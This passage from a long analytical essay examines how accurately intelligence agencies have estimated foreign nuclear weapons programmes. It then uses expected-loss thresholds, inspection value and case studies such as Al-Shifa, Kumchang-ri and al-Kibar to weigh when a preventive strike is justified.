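In mid-1948 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953. Their estimate, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. A report had repeated the 1953 date five days earlier, according to the CIA's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). The National Security Archive describes another paper that repeated it three weeks after the explosion, just before Truman announced the test. The drafters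 had called such forecasts "at best educated guesswork" in an earlier estimate, but their 1948 range was still too narrow to include the actual date.

General Groves expected the Soviets to need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, and Truman thought they would never manage it. In War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, the historian Vince Houghton blames Groves's error on mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things the way one's own side did. Groves had asked the American firms that built his wartime plants how long the Soviets would take to copy them. Most were dismissive, but the president of DuPont thought the Soviets would need "at least four or five years" to build a plutonium plant if they had the basic plans. The Soviets tested a bomb a little over four years later.

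Iraq before 1991 was harder to assess because it hid much of its work. In 2002, Vice President Cheney recalled analysts telling him before the Gulf War that Saddam Hussein was five to ten years from a bomb. After the war, inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and few people expected anyone to revive. Postwar estimates of how far Iraq had been from a bomb ranged from months to a few years.

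India surprised the agencies twice. In August 1972 an American estimate put the odds of an Indian nuclear test in the next several years at roughly even. That was a good forecast, but the agencies then paid little attention to India and gave no warning of the test in May 1974. An internal review found that analysts had given "scant attention" to the few reports that hinted at a test, and that each group of collectors had assumed another was responsible. American and British analysts had also assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes.

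By 1998 it was widely known that India could build a bomb. The party that took office that March had said in its manifesto that it would add nuclear weapons to the arsenal, and its government tested them in May. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure to predict the tests for the CIA, found that American officials had expected India's new leaders to weigh the costs of testing much as they would themselves.

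### False alarms

In the mid-1950s the American agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. It never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. As Raymond Garthoff shows in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the early forecasts of when Soviet long-range missiles would be ready were nearly right. But the estimates jumped after the Soviets tested such a missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. When Soviet missile testing paused in 1958–59, the US Air Force concluded that the missiles worked and were already going into service. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly saw the pause as a sign of technical trouble.

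Garthoff explains that analysts leaned towards the worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only leave their country with more defences than it needed. That may be a reasonable way to plan a defence budget, but it is much less reasonable when deciding on a preventive strike, because an overestimate can start a war.

The American attack on the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan's capital, shows how a government can strike on thin evidence. On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at the factory and at training camps in Afghanistan. American officials said the factory was involved in making VX, a nerve agent, and that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, had financial ties to it. The missiles destroyed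 the factory and killed a night watchman.

The chemical evidence was a single soil sample, which a CIA agent had taken near the factory in December 1997. A laboratory reported that it contained EMPTA, a compound used to make VX. To treat the factory as a target, officials had to assume that the laboratory had identified the compound correctly, that the compound came from the factory, that someone was using it there to make nerve agent, and that bin Laden was involved. The sample was evidence for the first assumption and weaker evidence for the second.

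Officials first said that the factory made no medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main producers of medicines for people and animals, and it had a UN-approved contract to supply Iraq with veterinary drugs. A businessman named Salah Idris had bought it that spring, but Washington learned that he was the owner only after the attack. The US Treasury froze about $24 million of his money but released it in May 1999 after he sued. A chemist hired by his lawyers found no EMPTA at the site. This is useful evidence but does not settle the question, because Idris was paying for the tests and the samples were taken after the attack.

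James Risen reported in the New York Times in October 1999 that State Department intelligence analysts had doubted the link to bin Laden before the strike. He wrote that a senior official later stopped them from issuing a report on their doubts. Tenet, the CIA's director, had reportedly told the President's advisers that the evidence was strong but less than ironclad. Clinton and several of his aides later told the 9/11 Commission that their own judgement had been right. The commission noted in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

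The 1998 US strike on the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan was probably a mistake. Nobody has shown conclusively that the factory had no connection with nerve agents, because the United States opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation. A former German ambassador guessed that the loss of medicines killed tens of thousands of Sudanese, but he did not base this on a count.

### Studies that seem to disagree

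Famous errors cannot show how often the agencies are right. Several political scientists have tried to count, and their answers look contradictory.

Alex Bollfrass compared how well American, British and German agencies had tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In an article for Good Authority, he wrote that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, and continental European ones about half the time. He also found that since the 1960s, agencies had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it.

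Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reached the opposite conclusion in their 2006 conference paper, *Misunderestimation*, which covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. They concluded that the United States had overestimated such programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. They thought the main cause was that existing policy distorted the estimates. Geoff Koch reports nine overestimates among the 16 in *Weapons grade*, his 2010 profile of Montgomery.

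Nicholas Miller examined an earlier question, whether the agencies could tell which states would seek the bomb at all. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), he scored about 200 judgements from American estimates written between 1957 and 1966. A judgement counted as correct if it gave an outcome more than even odds and the outcome occurred within the stated period, or gave it less than even odds and it did not. Nearly 80 percent were correct. The breakdown in his *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* shows how much the agencies improved (the counts here follow from his percentages):

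| | Correct, 1957–58 | Correct, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that a state was seeking or would seek the bomb | 14 of 32 (44%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Judgements that it was not or would not | 7 of 11 (64%) | 92 of 105 (88%) |

In the 1950s analysts repeatedly and wrongly expected countries such as Belgium, Canada, Italy and Japan to seek the bomb. Miller argues that they learned from these early failures. He finds the improvement even when he compares the same countries over time, and it had happened by 1960, before President Kennedy made the spread of nuclear weapons a higher priority. By the 1960s wrong denials that a country was pursuing the bomb outnumbered false alarms by 13 to eight.

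Miller's and Bollfrass's findings only partly contradict each other. The overpredictions in Miller's data come mostly from the 1950s and concern which states would seek the bomb, while Bollfrass's underestimates come from later and concern how far states had progressed. An agency can expect too many countries to seek the bomb and still be slow to notice the progress of those that do.

Montgomery and Mount are harder to reconcile with Bollfrass, because they too looked at progress. Some of the gap may arise because their nine of 16 counts countries, whereas Bollfrass's percentages count estimates, so a country that the agencies assessed many times counts for more. The periods also differ, since Montgomery and Mount go back to Germany in the 1940s. But the two studies also judged some of the same history differently. Montgomery thought the United States had overestimated North Korea, and in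 Koch's profile he doubts the claim that North Korea had a serious uranium enrichment programme. Bollfrass lists North Korea among the underestimates. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. This made the programme much harder to dismiss, though it did not prove that the warnings of 2002 had been right about scale or timing.

The scoring also depends on how researchers treat vague language. Miller left out 54 judgements, about a fifth of the total, because words like "could" and "might" made them impossible to score. A literally correct prediction can also mislead. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a closer study of estimates on India and Argentina, describes British intelligence's 1969 prediction that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India tested a device five years and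 four months later, and a minister who relied on the prediction would have been badly misled. West German intelligence often avoided error by making few predictions.

American assessments did not mention Argentina's secret enrichment plant before its government announced it in 1983, but they were right that a weapons programme was unlikely. Bollfrass thinks Argentina probably never intended to build a bomb, though historians still dispute this. With better information about the plant, analysts might well have reached a less accurate conclusion. Across both countries, he found that the agencies usually described existing capabilities accurately but were much less reliable about intentions. More intelligence about intentions did not reliably help.

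### How well officials judge probabilities

Leaders and their advisers also have to judge how far to trust an estimate. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending advanced courses at four institutions, including the US National War College. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned present facts, which Friedman could check at once, and some were forecasts, which he scored later.

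Statements that officials thought 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. Those they thought 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Even when officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Giving 90 percent to a true statement scores 0.01, and giving 90 percent to a false one scores 0.81. Lower scores are better. The average official scored 0.28, and most would have done better by answering 50 percent every time, which earns 0.25. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of their knowledge. Ninety-six percent of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about everything.

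The officials were also too ready to believe whatever claim they were shown. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average answers should have added up to 100 percent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. An official who is asked only how likely it is that a factory makes weapons may therefore give a higher number than one who is also asked how likely it is that the factory makes medicines.

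Friedman had a randomly chosen group spend two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Nearly all of this modest improvement came from greater caution, and the group still did worse than if they had answered 50 percent to every question.

These were quick survey answers, and officials would presumably take more care over a decision about war. Professional analysts have sometimes done better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. American analysts in Miller's data were overconfident overall. Outcomes they presented as certain occurred 78 percent of the time, though the figure rose to 94 percent in the 1960s. The survey is therefore better evidence about how leaders react to an estimate than about how often the estimate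 is wrong.

### What the counts leave out

Much of the record is still secret. Miller's data end in 1966. He also scored an estimate from 1974, which did about as well as those of the 1960s, but the later ones he found used a shorter forecasting period and were not comparable. The best figures are therefore about 60 years old and cover only one subject. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), an essay on Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office responsible for these estimates, describes the office's wider predictive record as "decidedly mixed".

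Failures also become public more readily than successes. As Bollfrass points out, legislators and journalists investigate when an agency gets something badly wrong, but not when a routine estimate proves correct. This makes the agencies look worse than they are. But some misses never become public. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before admitting this in 1993. If it had said nothing, researchers might still be arguing over how to score the estimates.

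Forecasts can also change what happens. If a government learns that an ally may seek the bomb and persuades it not to, a researcher may later count the warning as a false alarm. Some of the errors of the 1950s may be of this kind, since West Germany held back partly because it worried about the American reaction. A state that never starts a programme because it fears an attack will not appear in the data.

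Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, compares three tests of intelligence: whether it was accurate, whether analysts followed sound methods, and whether they influenced a decision. He finds all three imperfect. For someone deciding whether to strike, though, the record of accuracy is the hardest to do without.

### A fair starting point

Between 1957 and 1966, American agencies were right in 57 of the 83 cases (69 percent) in which they judged that a state was seeking or would seek the bomb. A decision-maker could reasonably start by assuming that such a judgement has about a 70 percent chance of being right. That figure should be closer to 85 percent for an agency with a long record of checked judgements about similar programmes, and closer to 45 percent for one new to the problem, as the American agencies were in 1957. Even this range may be too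 narrow, because the 83 judgements include repeated assessments of the same countries, many of which were allies with little reason to hide their activities from Washington.

The figure applies to the claim that a state wants a weapon. A claim about a particular building should start with a lower probability, because the state might have a programme somewhere else. If there is a 70 percent chance that the programme exists and, if it does, an 80 percent chance that the suspected site is part of it, the chance that a strike would hit a real weapons site is 56 percent. There is no good count of how often claims about particular sites have been wrong. The Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was real, the suspected nuclear site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea turned out to be empty tunnels, and the claim about Al-Shifa remains unproven.

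The record since the 1960s suggests that a programme known to exist is more likely to be ahead of its estimated dates than behind them. This is a reason to allow for an earlier date, but it is not evidence that a suspected programme exists.

The starting figure also reflects the sort of evidence that normally persuades analysts. An official who starts at 70 percent and then raises the figure because of the satellite pictures behind the estimate is counting those pictures twice. The figure should change only for something that makes the case stronger or weaker than usual. Suppose that the judgement depends on a single unvetted source, and that such dependence is twice as common among false alarms as among correct warnings. The odds that the estimate is correct then fall from 7:3 to 7:6, or about 54 percent.

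## Deciding how much evidence is enough and whether to wait for more

A government that puts the chance of a secret weapons programme at 54 or 70 percent still has to decide whether that is enough to act on. The same figure might be high enough to justify sending in inspectors but far too low to justify bombing a factory. How sure a government needs to be depends on what it would lose by attacking a state that has no programme or by leaving a real programme alone.

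### The threshold probability

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, and L the loss if a real programme matures. L is an average over everything the rival might do with the weapon, including nothing, so someone who trusts deterrence will give it a low value. A strike averts only a share s of that loss, because it may miss something or only delay the programme. It also does harm C, in lives, money, retaliation and political damage, whether or not the threat is real. If the threat is not real, the attacker suffers an additional harm M, for example because other governments will not believe its next warning.

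| | The threat is real | The threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | C + (1 − s)L | C + M |
| Do not strike | L | 0 |

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives an expected loss of C + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)M for striking and pL for not striking. Striking has the lower expected loss when

p > (C + M) / (sL + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. Suppose that L is 100, C is 20, M is 10 and s is 0.4. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios matter. The threshold is then 30/50, or 60 percent. Comparing the two kinds of strike gives the same threshold. A strike on a real programme averts 40 units of loss and causes 20, a net gain of 20. A strike on an innocent state causes a loss of 30. The odds that the threat is real must therefore be better than 30 to 20, a probability of 60 percent.

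The threshold moves a long way when these figures change:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| The strike costs 10 instead of 20 | 40% |
| The strike costs 40 | 100% |
| The strike averts 80 percent of the loss instead of 40 | 33% |
| The strike averts 20 percent of the loss | 100% |
| Hitting an innocent target costs an extra 50 instead of 10 | 78% |
| The loss from a mature programme is 1,000 instead of 100 | 7% |

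Where the threshold is 100 percent, a strike would only break even if the programme certainly existed, so no amount of intelligence could justify it. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, make the same point about the Iraq war. The public debate was mostly about whether the weapons were real. But a real threat is not enough reason to attack, because the attack may do more harm than it prevents, and an uncertain threat can be large enough to justify one.

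Governments can misjudge the cost of a strike as badly as the threat. According to the politics blog Duck of Minerva, American officials expected a war in 2003 to cost far less than facing a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein. One group of economists forecast about $125 billion in spending and 35,000 deaths over 30 years. A later study cited by Stern and Wiener counted $268 billion and 32,000 deaths in the first two to three years. An air raid costs much less than an invasion, but its planners have to allow for the war it might start. In the example, a planner who puts the cost at 10 when it is 20 will strike at 40 percent and think the decision cautious.

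The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. If civilians in the target state bear half the losses from the strike and the attacker ignores them, the threshold drops from 60 to 40 percent, even though the evidence about the programme hasn't changed.

### Counting one report twice

Suppose an official puts the chance of a secret programme at 20 percent before any reports arrive. (The 70 percent starting point suggested earlier is for a judgement that an agency has reached after weighing its reports.) A source then says the programme exists. Sources of this kind report a programme in 80 percent of cases where there is one and 20 percent of cases where there isn't.

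Out of 100 such cases, 20 would involve a real programme and 80 would not. The source would report a programme in 16 of the 20 and in 16 of the 80. Half of those 32 reports would be right, so the official should now put the probability at 50 percent, below the threshold of 60 percent.

A week later a friendly foreign service passes on a matching report. If it comes from a separate, equally reliable source, the probability rises to 80 percent, because 12.8 of the 16 real cases would produce a second report and only 3.2 of the 16 false ones would. If it comes from the same source, the probability stays at 50 percent. An official who mistakes the copy for a second source will think the evidence is comfortably past the threshold and order a strike that has an even chance of hitting an innocent state.

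Intelligence services protect their sources, even from allies, so often nobody knows whether a report is a copy. If there is a 50 percent chance that the second report is a copy, it raises the probability only to 60 percent, which is exactly the threshold. Two agencies that study the same satellite photograph are also not independent, however strongly they agree. Finding out where each claim started is more useful than counting the reports.

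### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 intelligence officers told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist shortly before the 11 September attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our ...". In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind argues that this made mere suspicion the standard for American action.

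With the figures used above, the rule leads to a terrible decision. At a probability of one percent, striking has an expected loss of 30.5, compared with 1 for doing nothing. For the threshold to fall to one percent, the loss from a mature programme would have to be about 7,500, or 75 times as large. A nuclear explosion in a major city might be that much worse than an ordinary raid, so the rule is not absurd for every threat.

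Cheney's standard also makes more sense for small responses, such as questioning a scientist or tracing a shipment, which might use resources worth 0.3 units and do almost no harm if the suspicion is wrong. If such a response averted 40 percent of a loss of 100 units, it would be worth doing at any probability above about 0.75 percent. Cheney was talking about a possible terrorist bomb, and many of the sensible responses to that are of this kind, but the standard causes trouble when officials apply it to war.

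In a 2008 essay for the London Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron shows how little Cheney's rule would exclude. Officials who were unsure whether Iraq had the weapons might still have put the chance at one in three or one in five. Under the rule, that was far more than enough to justify an attack, and there was no point in gathering more evidence. Almost any state that has ever attracted serious suspicion would qualify for attack.

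Waldron was reviewing *Worst-Case Scenarios* by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose main objection is that people who reason this way leave out the costs of their own response, some of which may also be catastrophic. In the case where the loss is 7,500 and the threshold is one percent, the strike itself might have a one percent chance of causing a disaster of the same size, perhaps by setting off a wider war. This would add 75 to the expected cost of striking and raise the threshold to about 3.5 percent. An official who followed Cheney's rule consistently would have to treat that wider war as certain too, and so could never strike.

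### Precaution on both sides

Cheney's rule is an extreme form of the precautionary principle, which is more familiar from environmental policy. The Rio Declaration of 1992 gives a moderate version, which says that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. Stern and Wiener compare statements by environmentalists with President Bush's case for early military action and find much the same argument. "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long," Bush said in 2002. That year Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister and a leading Green, asked the UN what new facts justified the risk of war in Iraq, much as industry asks for evidence when Greens want to restrict a chemical.

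The precautionary principle can support a strike, because a rival's bomb would be a grave and possibly permanent danger. It can equally support leaving the rival alone, because a war would also be grave, its deaths would be permanent, and nobody can be certain how far it would spread. Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* describes Sunstein's conclusion that the principle is incoherent, since any effort to reduce one danger uses up resources and affects other dangers. This objection succeeds against strict versions of the principle. Some advocates require any precaution to be proportionate and to pass a comparison of costs and benefits, but then that comparison decides whether to strike, and it again requires a threshold for how much evidence is enough.

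Many versions also shift the burden of proof to the suspect. This can encourage a government with nothing to hide to open its sites. But if officials grow more suspicious whatever the suspect answers, they are no longer using the answers as evidence. In 2002, as Stern and Wiener point out, Saddam Hussein had no answer that would have helped him. If he had handed over some weapons, officials would have suspected that he had more, and if he had said he had none, they would have accused him of stonewalling.

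### When nobody trusts the probabilities

The threshold is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it, and officials may have no sound basis for choosing between 40 and 80 percent. Ben-Haim's *Uncertainty and Deterrence* proposes a method that does not need a probability. The planner decides on the worst acceptable outcome, then chooses the option that stays within that limit even if the planner's information is badly wrong.

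In the running example, the expected loss is 100p for not striking and 30 + 50p for striking. If a government's best guess for p is 0.5, not striking looks better, with an expected loss of 50 against 55. But suppose the government doesn't trust its guess and mainly wants to keep the expected loss below 70. Not striking does so if p is below 0.7, and striking does so if p is below 0.8. Striking is therefore the better choice by this standard, because it leaves more room for error. If the limit is 50 instead, not striking is better, because it meets the limit for any p below 0.5, while striking meets it only for p below 0.4.

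Ben-Haim illustrates the method with Israel's decision to attack Egypt in June 1967. There was reason to think war would not come, since Egypt had sent troops into Sinai in a similar crisis in 1960 and then withdrawn them. But if Israel had waited and Egypt had attacked this time, a strike on Israel's few airfields could have been disastrous. Twelve of the 14 ministers voted for war. Ben-Haim claims only that they could have reasoned this way, not that they did.

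Uncertainty can also be a reason for restraint, because doubts about how a war would go make attacking riskier, just as doubts about what the rival will do make waiting riskier. A leader who says "we can't take the chance" may have either risk in mind. One weakness of the method is that its answer depends heavily on the limit the planner picks. In the example, raising the limit from 50 to 70 changes the answer from peace to war.

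### What waiting is worth

So far the choice has been between striking now and never striking, but a government can often find out more before it decides. It can't undo a strike, but if it waits, it can usually still strike later. The benefit of keeping that choice open while it learns more is called the option value of waiting.

At p = 0.7, striking now has an expected loss of 65 and never striking has an expected loss of 70, so a government that considered only these two would strike. Suppose instead that it can arrange an inspection that will settle the question. If there is no programme, it does not strike and loses nothing. If there is one, it strikes and loses 80, made up of the 20 that the strike costs and the 60 that the strike fails to avert. But there is a chance, w, that a real programme escapes reach before the inspection is over, for example because the rival finishes the weapon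 or moves the equipment deep underground. In that case the loss is 100. The expected loss from waiting is therefore

0.7 × (80 + 20w) = 56 + 14w

This is less than 65 as long as w is below about 0.64, so the government would do better to wait even if a real programme had a 50 percent chance of escaping. Waiting gains so much because there is a 30 percent chance that no programme exists, in which case the government avoids the entire loss from a mistaken strike.

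| Probability that the threat is real | Strike now | Never strike | Wait (if w is 0) | Waiting is best if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 50 | 40 | 1 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | 48 | 1 |
| 70% | 65 | 70 | 56 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 70 | 80 | 64 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 75 | 90 | 72 | 0.17 |

An inspection is most valuable at the threshold, where the government is least sure what to do. It saves up to 12 units at 60 percent but at most 3 at 90 percent, where a modest risk of escape cancels the benefit.

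Real inspections can miss a programme or report one that does not exist. If, at p = 0.7, inspectors would find a real programme only 80 percent of the time, the government will sometimes leave a real programme alone after a clean report, and waiting is better only if w is below 0.55. If they would find it only half the time, the limit falls to 0.29. With these figures, whatever the detection rate, waiting is better only if the chance of finding a real programme while it is still within reach is more than about 36 percent. False accusations further reduce the benefit of waiting. If inspectors with an 80 percent detection rate would also wrongly report a programme at one innocent site in five, w has to be below 0.39.

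An inspection can also be too weak to be worth holding. If the inspectors would find a real programme only 30 percent of the time, a clean report lowers the probability that one exists from 70 to about 62 percent. That is still above the threshold, so the government would strike whatever the inspectors found. Officials can test for this in advance by writing down which results, if any, would make them call off the attack.

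A suspected state may refuse to let inspectors in even if it has no bomb, so a refusal does not prove that it has one. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, analyse a game in which some governments would rather be attacked than open their sites, because opening them would do too much damage to their standing at home or abroad. They think Saddam Hussein's government may have been one of these. In their model, the stronger state may attack a weaker state that has no bomb, even when its intelligence correctly indicates this, because the weaker state has refused inspection.

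A refusal is therefore weaker evidence the more often innocent governments refuse. If 90 percent of states with a programme would refuse and 60 percent of states without one would too, a refusal raises the probability of a programme from 70 to about 78 percent. Governments that know they are suspected may also hide things or bluff, which makes every signal harder to interpret.

### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

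In 1998 American intelligence was watching a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, near the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme, and building a new reactor of the Yongbyon type would have broken that agreement.

The suspicion was reasonable. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the amount of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor or a plant to extract plutonium, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have been part of a cooling system. FAS's *Kumchangni* mentions South Korean reports of high-voltage wire and a large military guard. In October a South Korean opposition politician said the site would begin operating in four to six years, and that North Korea would soon be able to make eight to ten bombs a year.

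North Korea said at first that the site was for storing food, and asked for $300 million to let the Americans look. In March 1999 it dropped that demand and agreed to a visit. After the visit, the World Food Program and others sent 600,000 tons of food aid, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative values at roughly $300 million. The American government insisted that its food aid was strictly humanitarian, according to the Arms Control Association.

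A team of 14 Americans spent three days at the North Korean site in May. According to the State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they walked through all the underground areas several times, and measured and filmed them. Nearly all the tunnels were bare rock, and they saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there. A second team found the site unchanged a year later.

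Finding the site empty was weaker evidence than it sounds, because a half-built reactor site would have been empty too. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reports that the department's spokesman, James Rubin, said construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would expect to see relevant equipment. The measurements were much more useful, because they showed that the layout was unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon and poorly designed for extracting plutonium. American experts concluded that North Korea was building neither kind of facility at Kumchang-ri, but that it could adapt the space with substantial changes. The visit could not show what North Korea had originally meant to do there, or whether it was doing something elsewhere.

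Waiting had only small disadvantages in this case. Even under the alarming forecast, North Korea needed at least four years, and the inspectors got in after seven months. If w was 0.05, the expected loss in the example was about 57 for waiting and 65 for an immediate strike. The food was expensive, but it also fed people during a famine. A raid on the unfinished tunnels could have started a war in Korea.

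### The closing window

People who want to strike early often say that the chance will soon be gone. Before the invasion of Iraq, Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, argued that the real choice was between a costly war now and an unimaginably costly one later, after Saddam had a nuclear weapon. Stern and Wiener quote this as a case for acting on an uncertain but growing danger. Pollack's argument leaves out the possibility that no war would ever be necessary, which turned out to be the important one. The chance to stop a programme can be lost only if the programme exists, so the argument assumes much of what the intelligence has to establish.

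The argument against waiting can still be right. Stern and Wiener cite a list by the political scientist Peter Feaver of 11 cases between 1949 and 2003 in which a weapons programme turned out to be further along than analysts had thought. The list leaves out overestimates, so it cannot show which error is more common, but it suggests that a government that knows a programme is real should not assume it has plenty of time. A UN panel on the use of force also conceded in 2004 that acting early might do less harm in some cases, for example by avoiding the fallout from a bombed reactor.

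But delay often makes a strike less effective without ruling it out. Suppose that waiting for an inspection is certain to reduce the share of the loss that a strike averts from 40 percent to 30. At p = 0.7, the expected loss from waiting is then 63, still lower than the 65 from striking now. Waiting would be a mistake only if it made the strike more than about a third less effective.

Pressure to act soon can also come from the attacker's own preparations. In March 2003, UN inspectors wanted months more in Iraq, but an invasion force was already waiting in Kuwait. Keeping it there was expensive, and its commanders had to consider the weather. These were real reasons not to wait, but they were not evidence that the target would soon be out of reach.

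Officials who claim that time is running out should name the event that will end the opportunity to strike and estimate when it will happen. An intelligence service can look for events such as moving centrifuges into a mountain, loading fuel into a reactor or finishing an air-defence system. A general warning that the rival grows stronger every day is much harder to check, and officials could make it in any year about almost any rival.

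### The reactor at al-Kibar

In April 2007 Israeli officials brought to Washington dozens of photographs of a large building in the desert of eastern Syria, some taken inside. American analysts had been watching the site since 2005 and called it "enigmatic". The photographs seemed to show a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, which had produced the plutonium for North Korea's first nuclear test six months earlier. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked President Bush to bomb the building.

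Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes how hard American officials tried to avoid repeating the mistake of 2002. After a CIA-led group had confirmed the Israeli claims, they gave the evidence to a private analyst and a group of senior CIA analysts, none of whom had seen it before. They asked the private analyst, who had a top-secret clearance, to argue that the building was a reactor. They showed him the pictures without telling him where the building was, and within days he identified it as a North Korean reactor. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told the agency's analysts to prove that the building was something else. They spent a week considering chemical weapons, missiles and even a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad. The best alternative they could find was that Syria had built a fake reactor.

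The CIA group's failure to find another explanation for the building is better evidence than the private analyst's success in arguing that it was a reactor. Someone assigned to argue that a building is a reactor may well succeed even if it isn't one, but capable people who spend a week looking for another explanation should usually find one if it exists. The two teams worked independently but relied on the same photographs, so their agreement made it unlikely that the CIA had misread the pictures but was much weaker protection against forgery. American satellite images provided a partial check against forgery.

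Hayden gave Bush four judgements, which Arms Control Wonk (2011) reproduces. He had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had been cooperating on nuclear work for ten years. He had medium confidence that North Korea had built it, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. Nobody had found a plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's fuel, or a team working on a bomb. Hayden's confidence was low because he lacked this direct evidence, not because he thought a weapons programme unlikely.

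Bush told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies said that it had a weapons programme. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's mission to destroy Syria's nuclear reactor*, Olmert replied that the missing weapons team might be inside Syria's secretive Scientific Studies and Research Center, and he did not think that the case depended on finding it. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, believed that the only purpose of such a reactor was to make a bomb, the Washington Institute reports. Israel was inferring a weapons programme from the building's design, while Bush wanted evidence of the next steps towards a bomb. The inference was fairly strong, since a state that hides a plutonium reactor in the desert is probably not building it to generate electricity.

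The two governments could have agreed on the probability and still reached different decisions. Suppose that both put the chance of a weapons programme at 70 percent, and that a strike on Syria's one known reactor would avert 80 percent of the loss. With the other figures as before, Israel's threshold would be 33 percent. The United States was further away and far stronger, so its loss from a Syrian bomb might be only half as large. It was also already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the harm to it from attacking another Muslim country could rise from 20 to, say, 35. Its threshold would then be 90 percent. These figures are invented, but the two countries did have different stakes. Ynetnews reports that Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, told the Americans that Israel could not accept an enemy with nuclear weapons, while American analysts warned that bombing the reactor could start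 a war.

The attack could have been dangerous for Israel, though, because Syria had missiles with chemical warheads that could reach the whole country. Israel did not publicly admit to the attack until March 2018, and its silence may have made it easier for Assad not to respond.

The time for a strike was also limited, because once the reactor was running, bombing it could have spread radioactive material near the Euphrates. American officials considered a covert raid but thought it too risky, according to Trade Arabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'*, and the CIA's deputy director said that sabotage would probably fail. Bush decided to reveal the intelligence at the UN and press Syria to dismantle the reactor under inspection. That plan would have kept the military option open for a time, but it would also have alerted Assad that the reactor had been discovered and given him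 time to strengthen his defences or move equipment. Olmert called the strategy "very disturbing". Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before Bush could try his plan.

An inspection at al-Kibar would have been less useful than the one at Kumchang-ri. Inspectors could have confirmed that the building was a reactor, but the Americans were already nearly sure of that. They were unsure whether Syria had a weapons programme, which might have been anywhere in the country, and a visit to one building could not have settled that question. Israel was prepared to act without proof of a weapons programme, so it had little to learn by waiting, and after a certain date a strike would become much more dangerous.

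Bush said he refused because of the lack of evidence for a weapons programme, but Zenko thinks Bush was mainly concerned about damage to American interests in the Middle East. If Zenko is right, even a confirmed weapons team might not have changed Bush's mind, because a strike could still have done more harm than it prevented.

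## Allowing for how the rival behaves when it is watched

A rival's decision whether to build a secret programme depends partly on how likely it thinks the other state is to notice and what that state would do about it. A government that relies on a threshold probability overlooks this, because it treats the chance of a programme as something it can estimate but does not influence.

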